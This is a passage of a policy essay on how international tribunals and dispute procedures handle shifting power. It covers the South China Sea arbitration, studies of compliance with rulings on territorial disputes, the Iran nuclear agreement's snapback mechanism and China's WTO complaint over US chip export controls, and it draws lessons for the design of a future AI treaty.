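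China refused to take part, and the tribunal went ahead without it. The award of 12 July 2016 favoured the Philippines on nearly every point. The arbitrators found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over the sea's resources beyond what the convention allows. They also found that none of the Spratly Islands entitled its owner to an economic zone reaching 200 nautical miles. They did not decide who owned the islands.

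The Chinese government maintains that the tribunal had no authority to rule. In China Daily's *Invalid 'arbitral award' muddied South China Sea* (2026), Ding Duo argues that the dispute is really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and that the arbitrators reached that question "through the back door of maritime entitlements". The arbitrators thought they could decide what maritime rights a rock carries without deciding who owns it. But the convention leaves disputes over a tribunal's jurisdiction to the tribunal. If a state could overrule the arbitrators on that point, it could veto any ruling it disliked.

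Power was shifting towards China throughout the case, and China's construction in the disputed waters added to the shift. Between 2013 and 2016, while the arbitrators were working, it built about 1,300 hectares of artificial land on reefs in the Spratlys, with runways and harbours. One of the new bases was on Mischief Reef, which the arbitrators later placed within the Philippines' economic zone, so full compliance would have meant giving up a working military base. Powell's analysis of concessions that change future bargaining power applies here, because China would have had to give back an advantage it had gained before the award. A tribunal ruling on chips would face a similar difficulty if one side could keep training AI systems during the hearings.

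The Philippines did not press its victory at first because President Duterte, who took office two weeks before the award, wanted Chinese investment. China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal for a time, but confrontations later resumed. In June 2024, Chinese coast guard crews blocked Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal. *10 Years On* (Connaroe, 2026) includes Philippine military footage of the incident. On the award's tenth anniversary, China's ambassador in Manila called the decision "thoroughly illegal" (Chen, 2026, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*).

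Nobody has imposed sanctions on China for rejecting the award, but the dispute has hurt China by pushing the Philippines closer to the United States. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have warned that the United States must defend Philippine forces if they come under armed attack in the disputed waters (Gomez, 2026, *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing*). This may deter China from sinking a Philippine ship, but it does not make China obey the tribunal. China's coast guard can still block boats and control a shoal without an attack serious enough to bring in the United States.

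Some scholars in the region argue that the award has changed behaviour anyway, by forcing governments to adjust their claims and giving smaller states a legal framework to write into their own laws. Helfer and Slaughter make a related general point in defending independent international courts. They charge their opponents with confusing compliance with effectiveness, among other errors, since a state may reject a ruling and still change its conduct because of it. The evidence that China has done so is thin. In its anniversary statement, reported in Global Times' *China rejects joint hype over South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026), the Foreign Ministry derives maritime zones from island groups, which sounds more like the language of the convention, but it also repeats the claim to historic rights that the arbitrators had rejected.

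### What larger samples show

Three famous cases cannot show how states usually behave. Political scientists have mostly studied territorial claims, which are important enough to cause wars and occur often enough to be counted.

Gent and Shannon (2014) modeled bargaining between states that can each go to war, and tested the model on compliance with arbitral and court rulings about territory. States were less likely to comply when a ruling required greater concessions from the stronger side. In their account, arbitration and adjudication can prevent a breakdown in bargaining, but states use them and obey them only when they expect the ruling to reflect the balance of power. If that is right, states will tend to defy a ruling once the balance of power has shifted from what it was when the tribunal ruled, even if the ruling matched it then.

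Strong states sometimes obey rulings that hurt their interests. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded Cameroon the Bakassi peninsula, which lies beside offshore oil fields. Nigeria was much stronger than Cameroon and had troops on the peninsula. It protested, negotiated for several years with help from the United Nations, and completed the handover in 2008. Losing Bakassi hurt Nigeria but did not threaten its survival, and gaining it would not make Cameroon the stronger country.

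Simmons (2002), in *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, also studied territorial disputes and treated compliance as a matter of weighing gains and losses. A government that obeys a ruling may lose valuable land, but refusing damages its reputation at home and abroad and forfeits whatever it could have gained from ending the dispute. Simmons found that governments were more likely to commit to arbitration when domestic politics prevented them from negotiating concessions directly.

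Mitchell and Hensel's *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007) examines attempts to settle claims over territory, rivers and maritime areas. It finds that states were more likely to carry out a settlement when an international institution had produced it through a binding procedure. The procedure may not have caused all of the difference, because states that accept binding rulings may already be more willing to settle.

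Mediated settlements have a different weakness. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helped the parties reach agreement in the short run but made those agreements less durable. A mediator may persuade the parties to accept terms they would otherwise refuse by offering aid, applying pressure or promising to monitor a ceasefire. Those terms become less attractive once the mediator loses interest or influence. An AI agreement that two rivals signed mainly under pressure from a third state would have the same weakness.

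Werner's *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) comes closest to the commitment problem, though it concerns settlements after wars rather than court rulings. Werner found that changes in the relative power of former enemies made renewed war more likely. The design of an agreement also matters. Ceasefires tend to last longer if they include demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers or joint commissions for handling disputes, even after allowing for the relative strength of the two sides.

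### Why high compliance rates can mislead

States choose which disputes to send to court. A government that could not accept losing will usually refuse to go, so judges mostly decide disputes that both sides could accept losing. We therefore cannot infer from high compliance in those cases how states would treat a ruling on a matter of survival.

A high rate of compliance with court rulings is weak evidence that states will obey rulings on vital interests if they rarely take such disputes to court. Suppose there are 100 disputes, 80 over money or minor borders and 20 over vital interests. States take 50 of the minor disputes and one of the vital ones to court, and the losers obey 47 of the minor rulings. The compliance rate is then 47 out of 51, or 92 percent, even though the loser defied the only ruling on a vital interest and the other 19 vital disputes never went to court. Treaty compliance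 can mislead in the same way, since governments may keep nearly all their promises because they mostly promised what they would have done anyway.

Comparing court rulings directly with negotiated settlements may instead underrate the courts. If governments go to court when talks have failed, as Simmons's findings suggest, judges receive some unusually stubborn disputes. But this applies to disputes that are hard to settle for domestic reasons, not to those in which a government fears for its country's independence, which rarely reach a court.

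The British and American governments screened the Alabama case twice, first when they agreed to arbitrate and again when Britain insisted on dropping the claim for war costs. The Nicaragua and South China Sea cases had little such screening, because the United States in 1946 and China in 1996 gave their consent long before they knew which disputes it would cover. When an opponent used that consent against them on a matter they considered important, both refused to comply.

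A dispute clause in an AI treaty would have to rely on this kind of advance consent, because nobody knows what the systems will be able to do and so nobody could list the disputes beforehand. The closest precedents are therefore the two cases that ended in defiance, rather than the larger number in which states agreed to go to court over a dispute they already understood.

### Complying without being forced

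Defenders of international courts reply that rulings never depended mainly on force. *International Tribunals*, a law review article on how such bodies work without the powers of domestic courts, argues that a tribunal's role is to promote compliance with an underlying legal rule. A tribunal can do this by making a violation harder to deny. When two governments accuse each other of cheating, outsiders may not know whom to believe, and a ruling gives them a finding from people with no obvious stake in the dispute.

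A ruling can also give a leader political cover. Voters and rivals who would punish a president for giving away territory may accept the same loss if a court has ordered it. Gladstone's government could pay damages over the *Alabama* without conceding that Sumner had been right. *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006) tests the political cover explanation against a realist one, and the link Simmons found between domestic deadlock and arbitration supports the political cover explanation.

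The political cover from a court ruling makes a concession easier for a leader who already wants to make it. That could help a declining state accept an unwelcome settlement. It does much less to make a rising state keep its commitments, because its leader may no longer want to concede anything once the state has grown much stronger. Cover would then help only if the leader still preferred to comply and needed an excuse at home.

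A ruling may also serve as a focal point, a solution that both sides settle on because each expects the other to do so. The bargaining range usually contains many possible divisions, and arguing over them wastes time and risks a fight, so it helps if a court picks one. Huth, Croco and Appel studied territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000 and argued that law helps states settle when the relevant principles are clear.

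A court ruling can work as a focal point only while it stays inside the range of settlements that both states prefer to war. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cause each of them losses worth a tenth of the prize. Both would then prefer any settlement that gives the first state a share between 0.4 and 0.6, and a court might give it 0.45. If the first state's chance of winning later rises to 0.7, the range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8. The first state would now rather fight than accept 0.45, however well known the ruling is. A ruling can therefore survive a small shift in power, but not one large enough to move the range past it.

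Reputation is the most likely of these to still matter after a large shift in power. A state that is growing stronger may still want loans, allies and trading partners, and breaking one agreement may make others harder to get. It may even have more to lose than before, because it expects to deal with the same countries for more years. But the Nicaragua and South China Sea cases suggest that other governments often continue their business with a powerful state in other areas despite its misconduct in one. In the earlier two-period example, a larger power shift required a larger penalty, and damage to reputation would have to provide that penalty.

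The penalty also depends on other states having something to withhold. A country that leads in AI but buys its chipmaking equipment abroad could suffer badly if its suppliers stopped trusting it. If the same country gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could take what it needed, and its reputation would no longer restrain it.

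## The Iran nuclear agreement and its built-in dispute procedure

The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 included a way to punish violations, which the judges and arbitrators who ruled against the United States and China had lacked. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If another party accused it of a serious breach, UN sanctions could return in about two months, and Iran's allies could not block them. This is the closest modern test of an agreement that limits a dangerous capability and has its own dispute procedure. The procedure brought the sanctions back in September 2025, but by then the United States had left the agreement, Iran had exceeded most of its limits, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

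### Limits that would expire

Iran concluded the agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed it unanimously six days later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

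The negotiators argued mostly about enrichment, in which centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb usually needs about 90 percent. Because the same centrifuges can produce both, the American consultants of 1946 had not trusted inspection of national plants. The 2015 agreement let Iran keep its plants but limited its centrifuges, enrichment level and uranium stock. Iran also had to remove the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium for bombs, and fill the core with concrete. The text attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) sets different durations for these measures, most of them counted from January 2016.

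| Measure | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the parties to bring back UN sanctions | 10 years from October 2015 | October 2025 |
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to at most 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| At most 300 kg of enriched uranium in stock | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | 15 years | January 2031 |
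| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

Officials measured the effect of the limits by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This did not include the further time needed to turn the uranium into a usable weapon. The Obama administration put breakout time at two to three months before the agreement and at least a year under it. The extra months would give other governments time to notice and respond.

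That margin was temporary. Iran could start making more advanced centrifuges after eight years, and after fifteen it could enrich as much uranium as it liked. Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero by that point. Iran expected to grow into an ordinary commercial producer of nuclear fuel, while the other parties expected to become confident that its programme was peaceful. If that confidence never came, they would face a more capable Iran and have fewer means of restraining it. Iran's opponents could therefore tell from the expiry dates roughly when it would become easiest for Iran to break its promise never to build a bomb. Without expiry dates there would probably have been no agreement, because Iran would not accept permanent restrictions that other countries did not face.

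The threat of UN sanctions was also due to expire more than five years before the limits on enrichment and stockpiles, so breaking those limits would have carried no automatic penalty during the last third of their term.

### From a complaint to sanctions in 65 days

Any party could start the procedure by complaining to the Joint Commission, a committee of all the parties. The commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint. If it failed, any party could pass the matter to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Either side of the dispute could also ask for an Advisory Board, alongside the ministers or instead of them, made up of one member from each side and one independent member. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, which the Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider.

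The procedure had no judge. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied after these 35 days, it decided for itself whether the breach amounted to "significant non-performance". It could then stop honoring some or all of its commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

After a notification, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism known as snapback. The sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts foreign companies had already signed, which made it a little safer for them to invest in Iran.

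The parties could also extend the first two deadlines by consensus. *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020) points out that the agreement does not limit how often or for how long they could do so. The main safeguard against abuse was a general duty to act in good faith.

### A penalty only for Iran

A country that wants the Security Council to impose sanctions normally needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. The negotiators avoided this by requiring the Council to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which any permanent member could veto to bring them back. Britain, for example, could have complained and restored the sanctions alone, even if every other country thought its complaint baseless. In 1946 the great powers had refused Baruch's proposal that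 they give up their veto over punishment, and snapback let them keep it.

Iran could also use the first stages of the procedure, but the last stage, snapback, was useless to Iran because it could only restore sanctions on Iran. A complaint to the Council that the United States was breaking its promises could have brought back those sanctions. Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying, which would have given the others grounds for snapback.

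The United States could also go back on its promises more easily than Iran could. To get relief from sanctions, Iran first had to disconnect about two thirds of its centrifuges and send most of its enriched uranium abroad, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to confirm that it had done so. The United States only had to stop applying its sanctions. The laws behind most of them stayed in force, and the American government promised to ask Congress to repeal or amend them only after eight years. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

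### Withdrawal and the first attempt at snapback

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. He objected to the expiry dates and to the agreement's silence on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. He argued that even a fully compliant Iran could soon be on the verge of a bomb. He restored American sanctions, and most foreign banks and oil companies left Iran because they did not want to lose access to the United States. Britain, France and Germany opposed the withdrawal but could not persuade their companies to stay. The dispute procedure had no effect on the withdrawal, the sanctions or the companies' departure.

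Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps it announced beforehand. On 14 January 2020 the three European governments began the dispute procedure against it. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the parties extended the first deadline on 23 January, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February. The Europeans left the matter in the committee because they wanted to put pressure on Iran without destroying what remained of the agreement.

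In August 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran by notifying the Security Council of Iranian breaches, although it had left the agreement two years earlier. It acted because a UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October and the Council had refused to extend it. American lawyers argued that the United States could trigger the sanctions because Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members rejected the argument, and the Council's president took no action. When the United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, almost every other government ignored it. No court had to decide whether a state that had left the agreement could still invoke its penalties, because snapback only worked if other countries recognised it.

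The Biden administration tried to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden could not give. Meanwhile, Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. By 2024, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the European snapback

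Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and while Iran and the United States were holding new talks. American forces struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June. A ceasefire followed two days later. Israel had never been a party to the 2015 agreement, so it had not promised to use the dispute procedure before attacking.

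The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, opposed the attacks on Iran. Its *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) accepts that the strikes set Iran's programme back and stopped its most sensitive enrichment. But key materials and technology survived. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attack began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, and the IAEA could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

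The European governments now had a deadline of their own, because their right to restore sanctions would lapse on 18 October. They offered to postpone the date if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not do enough to satisfy them, and on 28 August they notified the Security Council. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, too few to pass the resolution even without a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

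Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, arguing in part that the Europeans had skipped the agreement's own procedure. According to a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, that procedure has to start with a referral by one of the parties. The Europeans replied that they had made such a referral in January 2020. Russia and China refused to apply the restored sanctions, and on 18 October Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the agreement.

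Snapback thus worked as its designers intended but achieved almost nothing. American sanctions had already driven away most of the trade that the UN sanctions could have threatened, so the extra penalty was small. The threat would have been much stronger if Iran had been receiving the benefits it had bargained for. The approaching expiry of snapback also pushed the Europeans to act when they did. A government that will soon lose a means of pressure must use it before then or not at all, much as a declining state may fight before it grows weaker.

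### The war and memorandum of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, once more during negotiations, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel, American bases and Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in early April and then mediated talks on a longer settlement.

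Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. Iran repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The two governments left enrichment itself to a final deal, which they were to negotiate within 60 days. According to Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), talks on the nuclear issues would start only once the United States had begun to lift its naval blockade, allow oil exports and release frozen funds. Iran had moved first in 2015, and the new order of steps suggests how little it now trusted American promises.

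The memorandum provided for an unspecified "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance but had no procedure for deciding who had broken it, which mattered almost at once. Iran had promised only its "best efforts" to keep ships safe in the strait, and two weeks after the announcement the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels and struck back, as the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes. Negotiators still met in Doha at the end of June. On 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire "over", and American forces hit 90 targets that night, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). The 60 days ran out in August without a deal, and Trump ruled out an extension, although there were back-channel talks, according to The Irish Times' *Iran threatens new offensive while Trump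 rules out extending ceasefire deal* (2026).

In 2018 Iran had no good way to penalize the United States for leaving the agreement. It later found one by closing the strait, and Vice President Vance blamed the war for his party's defeat in the November midterm elections, but no settlement followed. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to work on domestic matters instead. The next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its enriched uranium, and asked for urgent access.

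Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that his country did not trust the United States but was ready to talk if it saw sincere intent, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He also said Iran was ready for another war.

### When suspicion is enough for an attack

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that the threat of preventive war deters arming that rivals can see, so the danger comes from arming they cannot see. Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power, and that most such shifts come from a decision to build weapons. A state that can hide this decision may hope to keep a weapon secret until it is finished, and a rival that knows this may attack without proof that the state is arming.

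Suppose a government would lose 50 if a rival built a bomb, and 20 if it launched a strike that reliably prevented this. The strike is worth making once the government thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival is secretly building a bomb. At that level of suspicion, six out of ten attacks would hit a state that was not building one. If the government would lose only 10 by striking, suspicion of 20 percent would be enough, and eight out of ten attacks would be mistaken. If it would lose 20 and the strike could avert only half the loss from the bomb, suspicion would have to reach 80 percent. Mistaken attacks are therefore more likely when strikes are effective and the attacker loses little by making them.

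Much of the Iranian record fits this. Nobody launched air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites while inspectors had the full access of the 2015 agreement. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, and Israel attacked three months later. A strike had also become less risky, because Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that might have retaliated for Iran. After the strikes Iran shut inspectors out, partly because it accused them of helping its enemies find targets. This left more room for suspicion before the second attack.

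The theory fits less well with Iran's open enrichment of uranium. From 2021 Iran enriched to 60 percent while inspectors measured the results, and for four years nobody launched air strikes on its enrichment plants. On a strict reading of the theory, the threat of attack should have stopped this visible build-up. One answer is that enriched uranium does not shift power much until somebody makes a bomb from it. The threat may have deterred Iran from taking that last step, but once breakout time fell to a week or two, inspectors might not have noticed it in time. Visibility had therefore lost much of its value even before Iran restricted inspectors' access. Besides fearing a bomb, Israel's leaders wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and weaken its government.

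The United States left the agreement mainly because of what it would later allow Iran to do, even though the arrangement was transparent and working. Secret arming therefore cannot explain why the agreement began to fail either.

### Paying a state not to build

In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), the political scientist William Spaniel offers a more hopeful theory. A state that could build a bomb will often accept concessions instead, because building is expensive. Spaniel argues that its rival has a lasting reason to keep making those concessions after the state agrees, because the state can still build a bomb and would start if they stopped.

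Suppose a state can secure 30 percent of a disputed benefit each year without a bomb and 50 percent with one, and that building it costs the equivalent of 8 percentage points a year. Building would leave the state with 42. If its rival concedes an extra 15 points a year, the state gets 45 and the rival keeps 55 instead of 50, so neither gains by ending the deal. But if the state has dismantled so much that rebuilding would cost 25 points a year, rebuilding would leave it with only 25, less than the 30 it gets without a bomb or a payment. The rival could then stop paying without giving the state a reason to rebuild. A deal that disarms a state too thoroughly can therefore remove the rival's reason to keep paying.

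This helps explain the terms of the 2015 agreement. Iran kept thousands of centrifuges, stored others under seal and continued limited research, so it could still threaten to expand its programme again. Its behaviour after 2018 also looks like an attempt to regain the benefits it had lost. It waited a year, then broke the limits in gradual, mostly reversible steps, and returned to negotiations in 2021 when the United States offered to restore the deal.

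In Spaniel's model, the central mechanism is that a state's ability to build nuclear weapons keeps its rival making concessions. This failed in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions even though Iran could still build. Trump seems to have believed that harsher sanctions would produce better terms, and he could threaten to bomb Iran if it moved towards a weapon. The ability to build protects a state's concessions only if its rival cannot easily destroy it. The model also assumes that each country is a single player that values the deal the same way every year, but a US election had replaced a president who wanted the agreement with one who had campaigned against it.

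The two theories also conflict. Debs and Monteiro's argument favours a state whose programme is easy to watch and slow to turn into weapons, while Spaniel's requires that the state could restart its programme soon enough to matter. A breakout time of one year was a workable compromise while it lasted. A state that agreed to hold back on frontier AI in exchange for chips or money would need a similar margin, but its length would be harder to set because nobody has a measure of AI progress as precise as kilograms of enriched uranium.

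## China's complaint over US chip controls at the World Trade Organization

On 12 December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the trade rules that most countries have agreed to follow, about American restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The United States was limiting China's computing power without its consent, whereas the parties to the Iran agreement had tried to limit a capability by consent. The case, DS615, appears to be the only one in which a state has formally taken a dispute over AI compute to an international tribunal. No panel has heard it in the four years since China filed the complaint.

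### The complaint

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the advanced chips used to train AI systems, and it planned to refuse most applications. The rules also covered some chips made abroad with American technology and the equipment Chinese companies needed to make advanced chips themselves. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, says they cover chips "critical for military advantage".

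China claimed that the controls broke four WTO agreements, according to the US Trade Representative's summary of the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. The main claims rest on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which generally forbids members to restrict exports except by taxing them and requires them to treat all other members alike. A rule that lets Nvidia sell a chip to Japan but not to China seems to break both principles, so the outcome would probably depend on whether an exception applied.

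China argued that the GATT's security exception did not cover the chip controls, because the real motives were political and economic. According to *WTO 安全例外条款解释与适用研究*, a Chinese law journal article on the exception, China said the controls were meant above all to preserve American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, as Reuters reported in *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. The US Trade Representative reserved the same position even in a routine letter letting Taiwan join the consultations.

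A WTO case begins with consultations. If they fail within 60 days, the complaining state can ask for a panel, usually of three trade experts, and the other side can block the request only once. China could therefore have had a panel by the spring of 2023, but there is no sign that it asked for one. USTR still lists the case as pending, and the latest documents it lists are the letter about Taiwan and one refusing a similar request from Russia, both from February 2023. China has since taken the United States to a panel over the clean-energy subsidies described in USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act*, so it has not given up on panels altogether.

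The nearest parallel is South Korea's complaint against Japan, which in 2019 tightened its licensing of three chemicals that Korean companies used to make chips and displays. antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries* records that Korea asked for a panel the next year. The WTO agreed to create one, but Korea dropped the case in 2023 when relations improved and Japan eased its rules. The dispute concerned materials for ordinary electronics, and both countries were American allies.

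### Who decides what national security requires

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States reads this as leaving the whole question to each member. But the article also requires that the action relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

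For about seventy years no panel ruled on what this meant, partly because governments avoided asking for a ruling. The first ruling came in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory. Russia said the panel could not review its security measures, and the United States supported that view. The panel disagreed, holding that panels can decide whether an emergency exists, but that a state acting in good faith has wide freedom to choose how to protect itself. It ruled for Russia because relations between the two countries had plainly become an emergency by 2016.

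On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its chip complaint, panels applied similar reasoning in cases that China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each brought against President Trump's 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The panels found that they could review the American security claim, as Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade*, and rejected it because a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations. Later that month, another panel ruled against the United States for requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China". The United States had cited China's suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms, but the panel noted that the two sides still traded and cooperated in many areas.

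The Hong Kong ruling is the most relevant to the chip controls because it concerned a real political conflict with China. Kim (2025) reads the panels as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations. The chip controls would probably fail that standard. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands at the last meeting. Their good relationship weakens the US government lawyers' case that there is an emergency.

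The United States might have a stronger defense under the clause on military supplies, since the same chips can train a chatbot or help design a weapon. The 2019 and 2022 rulings were based on the emergency clause, so it remains unclear how broadly "indirectly" supplying a military should be read. If it covers any product an army might find useful, it covers fuel, steel and most computers, and governments could use it to avoid most of their GATT obligations.

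### Appeals to a court without judges

A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. The United States began blocking appointments before it had any chip controls, complaining that the members exceeded their powers, especially in cases about duties on unfairly cheap imports. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals. According to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, the United States has now blocked a hundred attempts by other countries to start filling the vacancies.

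WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear appeals. Appeals in 25 disputes were waiting at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. It had already appealed a 2020 ruling against its tariffs on Chinese goods, after calling the WTO "completely inadequate" to deal with China, as Space War's *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations* (2020) reports. China, the European Union and others have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

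The United States can prevent a WTO ruling against its chip controls from becoming final. That would be less embarrassing than what it had to do after losing to Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice, when it vetoed enforcement of a final judgment.

### Controls, counter-controls and truces

The complaint did not slow the controls or lead to a ruling. The two governments instead imposed a series of new restrictions, pausing when the damage became too great.

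| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China |
| October 2023 | United States | More types of chip and equipment, and more countries |
| December 2024 | United States | More equipment, including some made abroad, and advanced memory chips |
| April 2025 | China | Licences for exports of certain rare earths |
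| October 2025 | China | Much wider rare-earth controls, with new ones on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology |
| November 2025 | Both | One-year truce after a summit in Busan, South Korea |
| January 2026 | United States | Case-by-case review for some chips it had usually refused to license |
| September to November 2026 | Both | Truce extended to 10 January 2027 |
| November 2026 | United States | Licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

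Manufacturers need rare earth metals for magnets, motors and many weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. China could therefore hurt the United States by restricting exports, without waiting for a tribunal. Under the truce, China paused its October 2025 rare earth controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026), but kept its main chip controls in place.

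Neither government can take a breach of the truce to a judge. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had kept its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He extended the truce anyway. Each side can punish a serious breach by quickly resuming its own restrictions, so the truce is close to self-enforcing as long as each still needs what the other could withhold.

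The arrangement soon came under strain. China confirmed the extension on 9 November. A week later, just before Trump left for a summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced the new rule on data centres, which took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi. China's foreign ministry said the restrictions ran "counter to the common understandings between the two countries", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). The truce remained in place after the meeting, but the chip dispute was still unresolved.

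Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

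The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says countries that tolerate evasion may face penalties, including limits on what they can sell to the United States.

Congress may go further. In December the House included three bills in its final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is meant to make smuggling harder, and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, including that of foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. As of 9 December Congress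 was on track to pass them within days. The United States could still license the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation older, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### Controls as a way to slow a power shift

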